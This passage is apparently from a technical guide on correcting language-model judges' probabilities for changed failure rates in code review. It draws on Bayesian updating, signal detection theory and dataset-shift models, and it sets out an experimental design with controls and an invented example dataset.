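A failure rate can be wrong because it comes from too few cases. If three of 30 patches failed, the estimate is .10, but a 95% interval runs from about .02 to .27. The corrected probability for a flagged patch could then be anything from .08 to .59.

A base rate can also come from someone with an interest in the outcome. Koehler and Shaviro warn that when a party in a lawsuit offers a rate from a small sample for no good reason, the court may suspect that the party picked it because it was favourable. Similar caution is warranted when a programmer writes in a patch's description that their patches nearly always pass.

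Doubt about the rate should reduce the adjustment. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the failure rate has fallen to 10% and a 30% chance that it is still 50%. The prior is then .70 × .10 + .30 × .50 = .22, and a flagged patch fails with probability .53.

The flag is evidence about the failure rate, because the reviewer flags half of all patches if the rate is still 50%, but only 26% if it has fallen to 10%. Seeing a flag therefore raises the chance that the rate is still 50% from .30 to .45. Averaging the two corrected probabilities, .80 for the 50% rate and .31 for the 10% rate, with the updated weights gives .53. The original weights of .30 and .70 would give .46, which is too low.

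A move from .80 to .53 is a little over half of the full correction on the log-odds scale. A judge that moves only this far after reading a new failure rate may be neglecting the base rate, or it may be reasonably discounting a rate that could be wrong.

### Jeffrey conditioning

Philosophers have studied the same adjustment as a general rule for changing one's mind. Ordinary conditioning applies when someone learns a fact for certain, such as that the reviewer has flagged a patch. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule in the 1960s for experiences that only change the probabilities of several possibilities. If the probability of failure changes to q, Jeffrey's rule gives the new probability of any other statement A as

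P_new(A) = P_old(A | F) q + P_old(A | not F) (1 − q).

The rule applies only if the experience leaves P(A | F) and P(A | not F) unchanged, a condition philosophers call rigidity. If A is "the reviewer flags the patch", rigidity means that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, which is the second premise. With q = .10, the rule gives the same flag rate as before, .26, and the same probability that a flagged patch will fail, .31.

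Jeffrey's rule applies equally well with flagged and unflagged as the two possibilities. If the probability of a flag changes to .26 and rigidity holds for those two instead, the new probability of failure is .356, which is the answer under covariate shift. The rule doesn't determine which set of conditional probabilities stays fixed, so anyone who uses it still has to decide which kind of shift has happened.

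The order of the steps can also cause mistakes. Suppose a reviewer sees a flag and gives a patch a .80 probability of failing. If it then reads that 10% of patches fail and changes its estimate to .10, it ignores the flag, because 10% is the probability of failure before anyone looks at the patch. Dividing the odds by nine avoids this mistake, because it gives .31 whether the reviewer does it before or after accounting for the flag.

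### Leaving the prior to the court

Many forensic scientists avoid choosing a prior by reporting only a likelihood ratio. An examiner who finds that a suspect's DNA matches a stain from the crime scene might report that the match is a million times more probable if the suspect left the stain than if an unrelated stranger did. The examiner doesn't give the probability that the suspect left the stain, because that also depends on other evidence, such as alibis and witness testimony, which the court weighs.

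If the other evidence puts the prior odds at 1 to 100,000, a match that multiplies the odds by a million raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of .91. If the prior odds are 1 to 10 million, the same match raises them only to 1 to 10, a probability of .09. The choice of prior can therefore decide a case, and an examiner who reported a probability would have to make that choice. If the examiner had already considered an alibi in choosing the prior, the court might count the alibi twice by combining it with the reported probability.

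A patch reviewer could do the same by reporting a likelihood ratio of 4 for a flag and 1/4 for no flag. The team would choose the reference class, judge whether its failure rate is credible, and multiply the ratio by its own prior odds. If the base rate changed, only the prior odds would need updating. The team could also recover the ratio from a calibrated probability by converting it to odds and dividing by the old prior odds, although with a general-purpose language model it would first have to estimate the unstated prior.

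A likelihood ratio still depends on the second premise. If the reviewer catches 95% of the patches that crash and 50% of those with subtler faults, and two thirds of failing patches crash, its sensitivity is .80. If a new code generator reduces the share that crash to one third, the sensitivity falls to .65 and the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 4 to 3.25.

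## When a change in prevalence also changes the evidence

A reviewer's sensitivity can change along with the failure rate because the mix of faults changes, or because the reviewer learns the new failure rate and becomes less ready to flag patches. Michael Birnbaum raised the second kind of objection to the cab problem in 1983. According to *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference*, the court's test used as many Blue cabs as Green ones, whereas a witness who knew the city might have realised that Blue cabs were rare and allowed for this when he saw the accident. If so, he would have needed a stronger impression of blue before saying "Blue", and his success rates in the test would no longer apply.

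### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory treats how well an observer can distinguish two kinds of case separately from how readily the observer reports one of them. On each occasion the observer receives some amount of evidence, which here is how blue the cab looks. Blue cabs look bluer on average, but the two distributions overlap. The witness says "Blue" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

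The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Psychologists call it sensitivity, but it differs from the sensitivity of a test, which the theory calls the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models decide to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

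c = −½ [ z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate) ]

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, and c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the witness is reluctant to say "Blue". The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide.

In the court's test, the hit rate was .80 and the false-alarm rate .20. Their z values are .84 and −.84, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. If the witness knows that only 15% of cabs are Blue and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, he should say "Blue" only when what he sees is at least 85/15, or 5.7, times as probable for a Blue cab as for a Green one. In this model, the log likelihood ratio at a distance x above the midpoint is d′ times x, so his criterion moves to (ln 5.7)/1.68 = 1.03.

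With that criterion, he says "Blue" for 43% of Blue cabs and 3.1% of Green ones. The likelihood ratio of his testimony rises from 4 to about 14, and the probability that the cab was Blue rises from .41 to .71, although his eyesight is no better than in the test. If he were more cautious still and said "Blue" for only 29% of Blue cabs, the probability would be .80. The popular answer is therefore easier to defend than it seemed, but only if there is reason to think the witness behaved this way.

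Language models can move their criterion too. Laubrock found that adding a sentence about the base rate to the prompt changed the criterion, c, by an average of .42 and sensitivity, d′, by only .13. If the patch reviewer learned that failures had dropped to 10% and adjusted fully, its criterion would move to 1.31. Of the next 1,000 patches, it would flag 32 of the 100 that fail and 14 of the 900 that pass. A flagged patch would fail with probability .69, but a team that relied on the old error rates would report .31.

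The flag rate would reveal this case, because it would be under 5%, well below the 20% minimum that the old error rates allow. A smaller change in the criterion would be harder to notice. The criterion can also depend on how bad each kind of error is. A reviewer that learned that the failure rate was 10% and that a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm would leave its criterion at 0.

### Graded scores

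Birnbaum's objection applies to yes/no verdicts because they combine the evidence with a threshold that can move. A graded score avoids the problem if the same patch always gets the same score. Suppose the reviewer sorts patches into three bands, with fixed boundaries at the old criterion, 0, and the cautious criterion, 1.31.

| Score | Share of failing patches | Share of passing patches | Likelihood ratio | Probability of failure at a base rate of .50 | At a base rate of .10 |
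|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | .32 | .016 | 20 | .95 | .69 |
| Middle | .48 | .18 | 2.6 | .72 | .22 |
| Low | .20 | .80 | .25 | .20 | .027 |

A reviewer using the old criterion flags the high and middle bands, while a cautious reviewer flags only the high band. At a base rate of .10, the probability that a flagged case is positive is therefore .31 for the first reviewer and .69 for the second. The probabilities in the table are correct for both, because they don't depend on the threshold for flagging.

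*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses confidence ratings in the same way. Each level of confidence acts as a separate criterion, so one set of ratings gives several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. Those pairs can also show whether one distribution is wider than the other, which a single yes/no verdict per case can't show. If the widths differ, the formulas above give the wrong criterion, but likelihood ratios calculated directly from the counts in each band remain valid.

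However, the scores have to stay fixed. If the prompt states the failure rate, the judge may lower every score, and the team will then count the change twice when it applies the prior correction. It is safer to leave the rate out of the prompt and correct the scores afterwards. The rest of the prompt should also stay the same. In Laubrock's experiments, changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by .78 on average, more than the sentence about the base rate did.

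### When the easy failures disappear

Even when the scoring method is fixed, a change in the cases can change how well it detects failures. The reviewer discussed earlier, for example, flags 95% of patches that crash and 50% of those with subtler faults. Among 1,000 patches from the old generator, 333 crash, 167 have subtler faults and 500 pass. The new generator removes 90% of the crashes but only 60% of the subtler faults, leaving 33 crashes and 67 subtler faults. The failure rate falls from 50% to 10%, but the remaining failures are harder to detect on average because a larger share of them are subtle.

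The reviewer now flags 65 of the 100 failing patches and, if nothing has changed among the passing patches, 180 of the 900 that pass. A flagged patch fails with probability .27, slightly below the corrected figure of .31. The error is proportionally larger for unflagged patches, which fail with probability .046 rather than the corrected .027. A team that trusted the correction would expect about 20 failures among the 755 unflagged patches and get 35.

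Passing patches can change as well. A better generator might write clearer code that attracts fewer false alarms, which would make a flag stronger evidence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* simulates a medical version, in which people have a disease if an underlying trait exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the trait's average makes the disease rarer. It also puts a larger share of the sick just above the cut-off, where a test easily misses them, and a larger share of the healthy far below it, where a test easily clears them. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by up to about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. The likelihood ratio of a positive result rose as the disease became rarer, whereas it fell in the crash example, so the direction of the error depends on which cases have changed.

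### Evidence from medical tests

A test's sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence in practice, although textbooks often treat them as fixed. Across 23 kinds of medical test and 416 studies, a test's sensitivity or specificity differed by between 0 and 40 percentage points from the lowest prevalence to the highest. The association was statistically significant for eight of the tests, and in all eight specificity was lower where prevalence was higher.

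In a larger set of 6,909 studies, specificity again fell as prevalence rose, but sensitivity increased. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds that a test detected a sick person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds that it gave a healthy person a negative result were .47 times those in the lowest quarter. On these figures, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of .80 where the disease is rare would have a sensitivity of about .85 and a specificity of about .65 where it is common.

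Such differences can matter for an individual patient. For one type of scan for a blood clot in the lung, the likelihood ratio of a positive result was about 18 where 30% of patients had a clot and 6.2 where 57% did. A doctor at a hospital with a prevalence of 30% should estimate the probability of a clot after a positive scan as .89. Using the likelihood ratio of 6.2 from the other setting would give .73, even with the correct prior of 30%.

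A change in prevalence alone doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is measured only in people with the disease and specificity only in people without it. Something else has to affect both prevalence and accuracy. Hospitals that see more of a disease may also see more severe cases, and doctors who expect a disease may read an ambiguous scan as positive, just as the witness's criterion moved.

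An unreliable reference standard can also make sensitivity appear to change with prevalence. Suppose all defective patches fail their tests, and 5% of sound ones fail by accident. The reviewer flags 80% of defective patches and 20% of sound ones, whether or not the sound ones fail. If half of 1,000 patches are defective, 525 fail and the reviewer flags 405 of them, an apparent sensitivity of .77. If a tenth are defective, 145 fail and the reviewer flags 89 of them, an apparent sensitivity of .61. The apparent sensitivity falls because accidental failures make up a larger share of all failures, even though neither the reviewer nor the defective patches have changed.

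### A specific prior with a general likelihood ratio

Choosing a narrow reference class creates a related problem. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (Weisenthal and Chowdhry, 2025) illustrates it with a patient who has a swollen leg. A doctor uses a checklist called the Wells score to estimate the probability of a blood clot from the patient's symptoms and history. The doctor then orders an ultrasound scan and updates that probability using the scan's published sensitivity and specificity. The prior is specific to the patient, but the accuracy figures are averages over many kinds of patients. A severe clot tends to cause more swelling and is easier to see on a scan, so the average figures are probably wrong for a patient with a very swollen leg.

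Their equations give the condition for avoiding the mismatch as independence between the test result and the patient's characteristics. The calculation instead requires independence among patients with the disease and, separately, among those without it. Swelling can predict a positive scan overall without causing a mismatch, as long as it does so only because patients with swelling are more likely to have a clot.

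In code review, suppose 70% of patches for hard issues fail, and the reviewer's sensitivity is .80 overall but .65 for hard issues, with a specificity of .80 for both. If the reviewer doesn't flag a patch for a hard issue, combining the 70% prior with the overall sensitivity gives a .37 probability that the patch fails. Using the sensitivity for hard issues gives the correct probability, .51. The error is smaller for a flagged patch, where the overall sensitivity gives .90 and the correct probability is .88.

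Weisenthal and Chowdhry suggest two remedies. Researchers can measure sensitivity and specificity separately for patients with different characteristics, or fit a model that predicts the disease directly from the characteristics and the test result. Both require more labelled cases than estimating a single pair of error rates does.

### One judge, two models

A similar problem arises when researchers measure a language-model judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that answered the same multiple-choice questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

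On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It accepted about 60% of Qwen's incorrect answers and 65% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was .048 higher than Qwen's. The table shows estimates of that difference, with negative numbers meaning that Qwen appears better.

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −.127 | −.173 to −.079 |
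| Rogan–Gladen formula, error rates from Qwen's answers for both models | −.330 | −.493 to −.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula, separate error rates for each model | −.002 | −.635 to +.528 |

When the judge rejected Gemma's correct answers, the formula lowered its estimate of Gemma's accuracy. Using Qwen's error rates for Gemma therefore made the comparison worse than no correction, and the interval was narrow despite the error. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen's rates gave an estimated difference of −.218. Using separate rates for each model avoided a narrow interval around a wrong estimate, but the judge was so poor at assessing Gemma that the interval was useless. An alternative estimator, which adjusts the human-labelled accuracy by a weighted difference in the judge's scores, gave a difference of +.149, which had the correct sign but was too large.

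Since the two models were almost equally accurate, this failure has little to do with the base rate. It shows that the distribution of evidence within each class can change when the base rate hardly does. Fiedler also derives the size of the error from borrowed rates. For the patch reviewer's estimated failure rate, it is

error = [ base rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − base rate) × change in specificity ] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1).

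In the crash example, sensitivity falls by .15, so the error is .10 × (−.15)/.60 = −.025, and the team would estimate a failure rate of .075 instead of .10. If specificity rose by .15 instead, the error would be −.225 and the formula would give an impossible failure rate of −.125. When failures are rare, a change among the passing patches causes a much larger error than an equal change among the failing ones.

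Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and checking whether the values differ, but a difference that is not statistically significant can still matter. In mathematics, where the two models' accuracies differed by only .003, the interval for the difference in sensitivity + specificity − 1 included zero for both judges. Borrowed error rates still made Gemma look worse by .089 with one judge and .057 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

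### Replacing the judge

Error rates can also go out of date when the judge changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by giving the same machine-learning research proposals to old and new versions of three open-weight models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test proposals, but the difference on the larger pool was too small to be sure of.

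Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a specific rationale for each, so someone reading the rationales might not have noticed anything wrong.

With the new version, 37% of the top-scoring 30% changed for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this change was chance, since running the same version twice also gave different selections. The new version added 12 percentage points to that background level for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

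Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a judge can change. If its scores have all moved by a similar amount, a team can recalibrate it. If it ranks cases differently, the team has to score the old cases again or keep the old judge, because two cases with the same old score may have different new ones. If it no longer separates cases, the team shouldn't use it at all. Even for Qwen, whose average was fairly easy to correct, a single straight-line conversion from old to new scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed.

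Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judges, on cases of the kind that the new judge will assess. Mistral-Small 3.2 still separated good from bad in 48 code-review cases, but that result would have justified using it only for code, not for proposals. The audit's thresholds are provisional, since Zhang and Yang set them after seeing some of their data. Their rule did later indicate recalibration for the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and recalibrating on the audit cases reduced disagreement about which proposals passed a cut-off from 33% to 19% in the larger pool.

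### Between prior-probability shift and arbitrary change

Researchers have proposed assumptions that are weaker than prior-probability shift but still allow a correction. Two of these assumptions split the evidence X into a part Z, such as the difficulty of an issue, and the rest, W, such as the reviewer's score.

| Model | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability shift | P(Y given Z) changes, and P(Z) may change too | P(W given Y and Z) |
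| Sparse joint shift | P(Y, Z), in any way, where Z is a small part of the evidence | P(W given Y and Z) |
| Factorizable joint shift | P(Y) and P(X), by one factor that depends on the outcome and another that depends on the evidence | The likelihood ratios of different pieces of evidence, relative to one another |

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, introduced conditional probability shift with an example about age. In the source population, 40% of people over 40 and 20% of younger people have a disease. In the target population, the shares are 50% and 10%. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall base rate is 30% in both populations, so the ordinary prior correction would change nothing. But if a symptom has a likelihood ratio of 4 in each group, a younger person with the symptom has a .50 probability of disease in the source population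 and .31 in the target population. For an older person with the symptom, the probability rises from .73 to .80.

The remedy is to apply the usual correction within each group, using that group's old and new base rates. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, derives the same correction for sparse joint shift. The two models differ only in that sparse joint shift also covers cases where only the mix of groups changes. In those cases the probability of failure given all the evidence stays the same, so no correction is needed.

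This approach would help the patch team if the reviewer's accuracy depended on difficulty but was stable for issues of the same difficulty. It would not directly help in the crash example, since nobody knows before running the tests whether a patch will crash.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) introduced sparse joint shift in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. They imagine a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, those who leave have the same mix of characteristics as before, and so do those who stay. Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can reveal such a shift, even if nobody knows which features are involved, provided that few features shift and the rest distinguish the possibilities well enough. Tasche notes that the assumption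 does not restrict the change at all if Z, the set of shifting features, includes all the evidence.

Tasche (2026) explains in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that a factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a prior-probability shift followed by a covariate shift. For the original patch reviewer, the likelihood ratio is 4 for a flag and .25 for no flag, so the first is 16 times the second. In the earlier covariate-shift example, the two ratios rose to 7.2 and .45, and the first was still 16 times the second. In the crash example, they became 3.25 and .44, and the first was only 7.4 times the second, so that change isn't a factorizable joint shift.

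Under a factorizable joint shift, the right correction still adds the same constant to every log-odds, because the factor that depends on the evidence is the same for failing and passing, so it cancels. But the constant may differ from the change in the prior log-odds. Under pure covariate shift, for instance, it is 0 even when the base rate has changed. The team can't determine the constant from unlabelled data without further assumptions, so it needs some test results.

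### Checking the scores within each class

With some test results from the new population, the team can check directly whether the distribution of scores within each class has stayed the same. It can choose new patches at random, run their tests and score them with the same judge and prompt as before. Choosing patches by their scores would change the distributions it wants to compare. The old scores should come from patches that the judge was not trained on.

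With a failure rate of 10%, a sample of 500 new patches should contain about 50 failures. According to the table of three bands, about 16 of them should score high, 24 in the middle and 10 low. Suppose the team instead finds 9, 22 and 19. If the old proportions are accurate, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 300 samples, so the failures have probably become harder to detect.

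Two common measures can summarise this comparison, and Tasche mentions both as measures of how similar two distributions are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative shares. Here it is .18, because 38% of the new failures score low compared with 20% of the old ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen new failure scores higher than a randomly chosen old one, counting ties as half. Here it is .38, whereas identical distributions would give .50. The team should then repeat the comparison for the 450 or so passing patches. That half of the check is more precise, and it is also more important because false alarms outnumber correct flags when failures are rare.

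A test on a small sample can miss a change that matters. If the team had only yes/no flags, with 100 old failures and 50 new ones, a fall in sensitivity from .80 to .65 would be just under twice its standard error. It is therefore better to calculate how much the corrected probabilities would change across the plausible range of error rates than to test only whether the difference is significant.

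If the check fails, the response depends on the pattern:

| Pattern in the new scores | Likely reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds have moved by about the same amount in both classes | The prompt or the judge has changed | Subtract that amount, then correct for the new base rate |
| The old and new distributions differ overall but match within groups, such as hard and easy issues | The mix of cases has changed | Correct each group separately, using its own base rate and score distributions |
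| The distributions still differ within groups | Failing or passing patches look different from before | Recalibrate the scores on the new labels |
| Failing and passing patches get much the same scores | The judge no longer separates them | Stop using its scores and find other evidence |

For the third pattern, the team can fit the constant and multiplier described earlier to the new patches' outcomes. The fitted probabilities already include the new base rate, so the team must not also apply the prior correction. Fifty failures are enough to fit two numbers roughly, but not a complicated model. If there are too few labels to fit even two numbers, the team should report a range of probabilities or use the observed failure rate until it has tested more patches.

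## How to test whether a language-model judge uses the base rate correctly

Leaving the failure rate out of a judge's prompt and correcting the scores afterwards is safer than relying on the judge to correct them. Many prompts mention a failure rate anyway. A team can test how its judge responds to that rate by changing only the rate and comparing the change in the reported probabilities with the exact correction. The test requires no test results, because the size of the exact correction depends only on the rates in the prompt.

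### The experiment

1. Choose about 100 patches that range from probably sound to probably faulty, and avoid those that the judge finds obvious. Don't let the judge run the tests, because a judge that knew the results would be right to ignore the failure rate.
2. Write a prompt with the issue, the patch, the surrounding code and a request for the probability of failure.
3. Make five versions of the prompt for each patch. Four contain a sentence giving the failure rate as 2%, 10%, 50% or 90%, and the fifth omits the sentence.
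4. Send every version several times, in random order and each time in a new conversation. A judge that saw several rates in one conversation might respond to the contrast between them.
5. Convert each reported probability to log-odds.

Kudum and colleagues used a similar matched design with two rates, .50 and .10. They balanced the order of the conditions, and the paired prompts they used to compare error costs differed only in the lines that gave the costs and the decision threshold. Two rates are enough to calculate a slope, but checking whether the reports follow a straight line requires at least three.

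The prompt should state the base rate in a way that justifies the full correction. "Assume that 10% of patches fail" doesn't specify which patches or whether the failures are of the usual kind. A better version is "Of 5,000 patches picked at random from the same source as this one, 10% failed, and both the failing and the passing patches were typical of their kind." The rest of the prompt shouldn't suggest a different rate, such as through a history of failed builds.

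### Fitting and interpreting the slope

The model to fit is

reported log-odds = case effect + slope × log-odds of the stated rate.

The case effect is a separate constant for each patch. It equals the fitted log-odds at a stated rate of 50%, because the log-odds of .50 are 0. If a judge reads the evidence correctly and corrects exactly for the stated rate, the case effect is the logarithm of the patch's likelihood ratio. The slope is the change in the reported log-odds per unit change in the log-odds of the stated rate.

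| Slope | Interpretation | New report for a patch rated .80 when the stated rate falls from .50 to .10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect of the base rate | .80 |
| 0.5 | Underuse | .57 |
| 1 | Exact correction | .31 |
| 1.5 | Overuse | .13 |

An average slope of 1 could come from slopes of 0 for some patches and 2 for others, so the team should also check that the log-odds of every patch shift by the same amount. The ranking of the patches should also be the same at every stated rate as when no rate is stated. Equal shifts between stated rates keep the ranking the same at those rates, but it may still differ from the ranking when no rate is stated. The team can compare rankings even when some reports are 0 or 1 and have no finite log-odds.

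To detect a judge that merely repeats the rate in its prompt, a team can compare its ranking of the patches with the ranking it gives when the prompt states no rate. Such a judge has a slope of exactly 1 and shifts every patch equally, but it gives all the patches the same probability. A team can test more directly whether a judge uses the evidence by damaging that evidence. *Noise-Response Calibration* describes a test that adds increasing amounts of noise to a judge's input over repeated trials and checks whether performance declines. Performance declined predictably for text but did not decline significantly on most of the tabular datasets.

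The observed changes can correlate highly with the expected changes and still be too small, so a test should also check that the slope is 1. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models respond to new evidence instead of new base rates. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was .74 but the slope was only .46. The changes mostly went in the right direction but were less than half as large as they should have been.

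A slope below 1 can also result from reasonable distrust of the stated rate. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the example of an observer who considers the source right with probability r and otherwise uninformative. If the source gives a rate of s, the observer's prior is

r × s + (1 − r)/2.

With r = .80, a stated rate of .10 gives a prior of .18, and a stated rate of .02 gives a prior of .116. Compared with a stated rate of .50, the log-odds fall by 69% of the full amount at .10 but only 52% at .02. A judge that simply gave the rate too little weight would fall short by the same percentage at both rates. A line that flattens at extreme rates suggests distrust, while a straight but shallow line suggests underuse.

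A slope above 1 is ambiguous too, because a judge may exaggerate everything. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, describes a model from the economist David Grether that gives the evidence and the prior separate weights. In terms of odds, it is

reported odds = (likelihood ratio)^a × (prior odds)^b.

Changing the stated rate reveals only b. To estimate a, the team needs evidence of known strength, such as the warning cards of Kudum and colleagues. Replacing a CLEAR card with a WARNING card of reliability .80 should raise the log-odds by 2 ln 4, or 2.77. If they rise by 4.16 instead, a is 1.5. If b is also 1.5, the judge weighs the base rate correctly relative to the evidence but is overconfident, and dividing all its log-odds by 1.5 would correct this. The division would not work if b were 1.5 and a were 1.

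The slope describes a judge together with its prompt. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) fitted a related regression to models' answers on 4,975 reasoning problems, using a single weight for the prior and the evidence together. The weight varied with the prompt and with how they obtained the probabilities, so they treat it as describing one set-up rather than a fixed property of a model.

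### An invented dataset

Suppose a judge reviews three patches at the four stated rates. The figures are invented. Each cell gives the reported probability, with its log-odds in brackets.

| Patch | Stated rate .02 | Stated rate .10 | Stated rate .50 | Stated rate .90 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .55 (0.20) | .68 (0.75) | .80 (1.39) | .88 (1.99) | 0.29 |
| B | .10 (−2.20) | .25 (−1.10) | .60 (0.41) | .90 (2.20) | 0.72 |
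| C | .02 (−3.89) | .05 (−2.94) | .20 (−1.39) | .50 (0) | 0.65 |

The log-odds of the four stated rates are −3.89, −2.20, 0 and 2.20, with an average of −0.97. Their distances from this average are −2.92, −1.22, 0.97 and 3.17. To get a patch's slope, multiply each of its log-odds by the distance for that rate, add the products, and divide by the sum of the squared distances, which is 21.0. For patch A, this gives

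(−2.92 × 0.20 − 1.22 × 0.75 + 0.97 × 1.39 + 3.17 × 1.99) / 21.0 = 0.29.

Every patch has a report at all four rates, so the slope for the whole dataset is the average of the three slopes. That average is 0.55, which means the judge underuses the base rate.

Suppose also that the log-odds from repeated calls with the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of each patch's slope is then 0.20/√21.0, or about 0.04. The slopes of A and B differ by about seven times the standard error of their difference, so the shifts are not equal. The difference between B and C is small enough to be noise.

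The ranking of A and B is less clear. B overtakes A at a stated rate of .90, but the gap of 0.20 in log-odds is smaller than its standard error of 0.28. If the true slopes differ, the order must reverse at some rate. The fitted lines predict reports of .92 for A and .97 for B at a stated rate of .98, so a few more calls at that rate should show whether B ranks above A there.

Because the shifts are unequal, the team can't correct the underuse with a single adjustment. If all three slopes were 0.55, it could subtract the missing 45% of the correction from every report, which is 0.98 in log-odds at a stated rate of .10. For patch A, this would lower the report from .68 to .44, but the exact correction of its original .80 is .31.

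Three patches are far too few to show how the judge behaves in general. Because their slopes vary so much, a 95% interval for the average slope over all patches of this kind runs from about 0 to 1.1. With 100 patches and the same spread, the interval would extend about 0.05 on either side of the estimated average. Patches from the same repository may have similar slopes, so the interval calculation should treat each repository as a unit. Kudum and colleagues did this by drawing 20,000 random samples of whole repositories and recalculating their results for each sample.

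The team should decide before the experiment how close to 1 the slope has to be. If anything from 0.9 to 1.1 is acceptable, the whole interval should lie in that range. A wide interval that includes 1 isn't evidence that the judge makes the correction.

### Controls

Even a slope near 1 could have causes other than correct use of the base rate. The controls below test for the main alternatives, and for reasons a slope might be low.

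| Control | Result to expect from a good judge | Explanation that this result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls with an unchanged prompt | Differences much smaller than those between stated rates | Random variation |
| The same percentages in an irrelevant sentence | A slope of 0 | Anchoring, in which any printed number pulls the report towards it |
| A different cost of errors with the same failure rate | No change in the probability | A general response to what the team seems to want |
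| Different wordings of the failure rate | The same slope | A response to a particular phrase or to the order of the numbers |
| An arithmetic problem with no patch | The correct answer | Inability to do the calculation |

Repeated calls are especially important if the team measures only the size of each change and not its direction, because random variation then does not average out to zero. In the experiment by Kudum and colleagues, one reviewer's reports differed by an average of .154 between identical calls and .174 when the error costs changed.

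The prompt for the anchoring control might mention that 10% of the repository's files are documentation. Kudum and colleagues recommend testing irrelevant numbers because one of their reviewers often reported the exact decision threshold printed in the prompt, and they couldn't tell whether it was copying the number, anchoring on it or choosing a probability to suit its decision. If the slope is 0.2 for irrelevant percentages and 0.6 for failure rates, up to a third of the apparent use of the base rate may be anchoring.

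The control prompt that varies the error costs should leave out the decision threshold, so that only the costs change. It should ask only for a probability, because a judge that must also accept or reject the patch might report a probability that fits that decision.

Useful wordings include "10% of patches fail", "one patch in ten fails" and "90% of patches pass". All three give the same base rate, but a judge that is pulled towards any number in the prompt would give a higher probability of failure after "90% of patches pass". The order of the classes can also matter. When Laubrock reversed the order of two classes in a sentence giving their shares, one model's response to the base rate fell by nearly half.

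In a suitable arithmetic problem, 10% of items fail, a test flags 80% of failing items and 20% of passing ones, and the judge has to work out how likely a flagged item is to fail. The answer is .31. The original cab problem is a poor choice because a model may have memorised its answer of .41. If a judge solves such problems but has a low slope on patches, it can do the calculation and isn't applying it to code review, so more instruction in arithmetic probably wouldn't help.

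### Reports of 0 and 1, and average changes

Probabilities of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so they can't enter the regression. They can be very common. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychology experiment on language models and found that 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite, which happens when the probability in the denominator is 0.

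Probabilities of 0 and 1 have no finite log-odds, so researchers usually replace them with slightly less extreme values. Kudum and colleagues limit probabilities to between .001 and .999 before converting them to log-odds, but the choice of limit can determine the slope. Suppose a judge reports .01 for a patch at a stated rate of .50 and 0 at a stated rate of .10. Replacing the 0 with .001 gives a slope of 1.05, close to the 1 that an exact correction would give. Replacing it with .0001 gives 2.1, and replacing it with .01 gives 0.

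The team should try to prevent reports of 0 or 1 by choosing less obvious patches and asking how many failures to expect among 10,000 similar cases. It should still publish the share of such reports and repeat the analysis with several limits. If the verdict changes with the limit, the data don't support a verdict.

Averaging the changes in probability avoids the infinite values, but the average can't be interpreted without the starting values. Suppose the stated rate falls from .50 to .10 and a judge's average report falls by .22. If the judge started with reports of .95 and .20 for two patches, .22 is the correct average fall. If it started with .80 and .50, the average should have fallen by .45, so the judge made only about half the required change.

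### Scoring the judge on a balanced test set

The slope shows whether a judge responds correctly to a new base rate, but not whether its probabilities are accurate, because a judge with a slope of 1 may still misread every patch. Measuring accuracy requires test results for a set of patches whose actual base rate matches the stated one.

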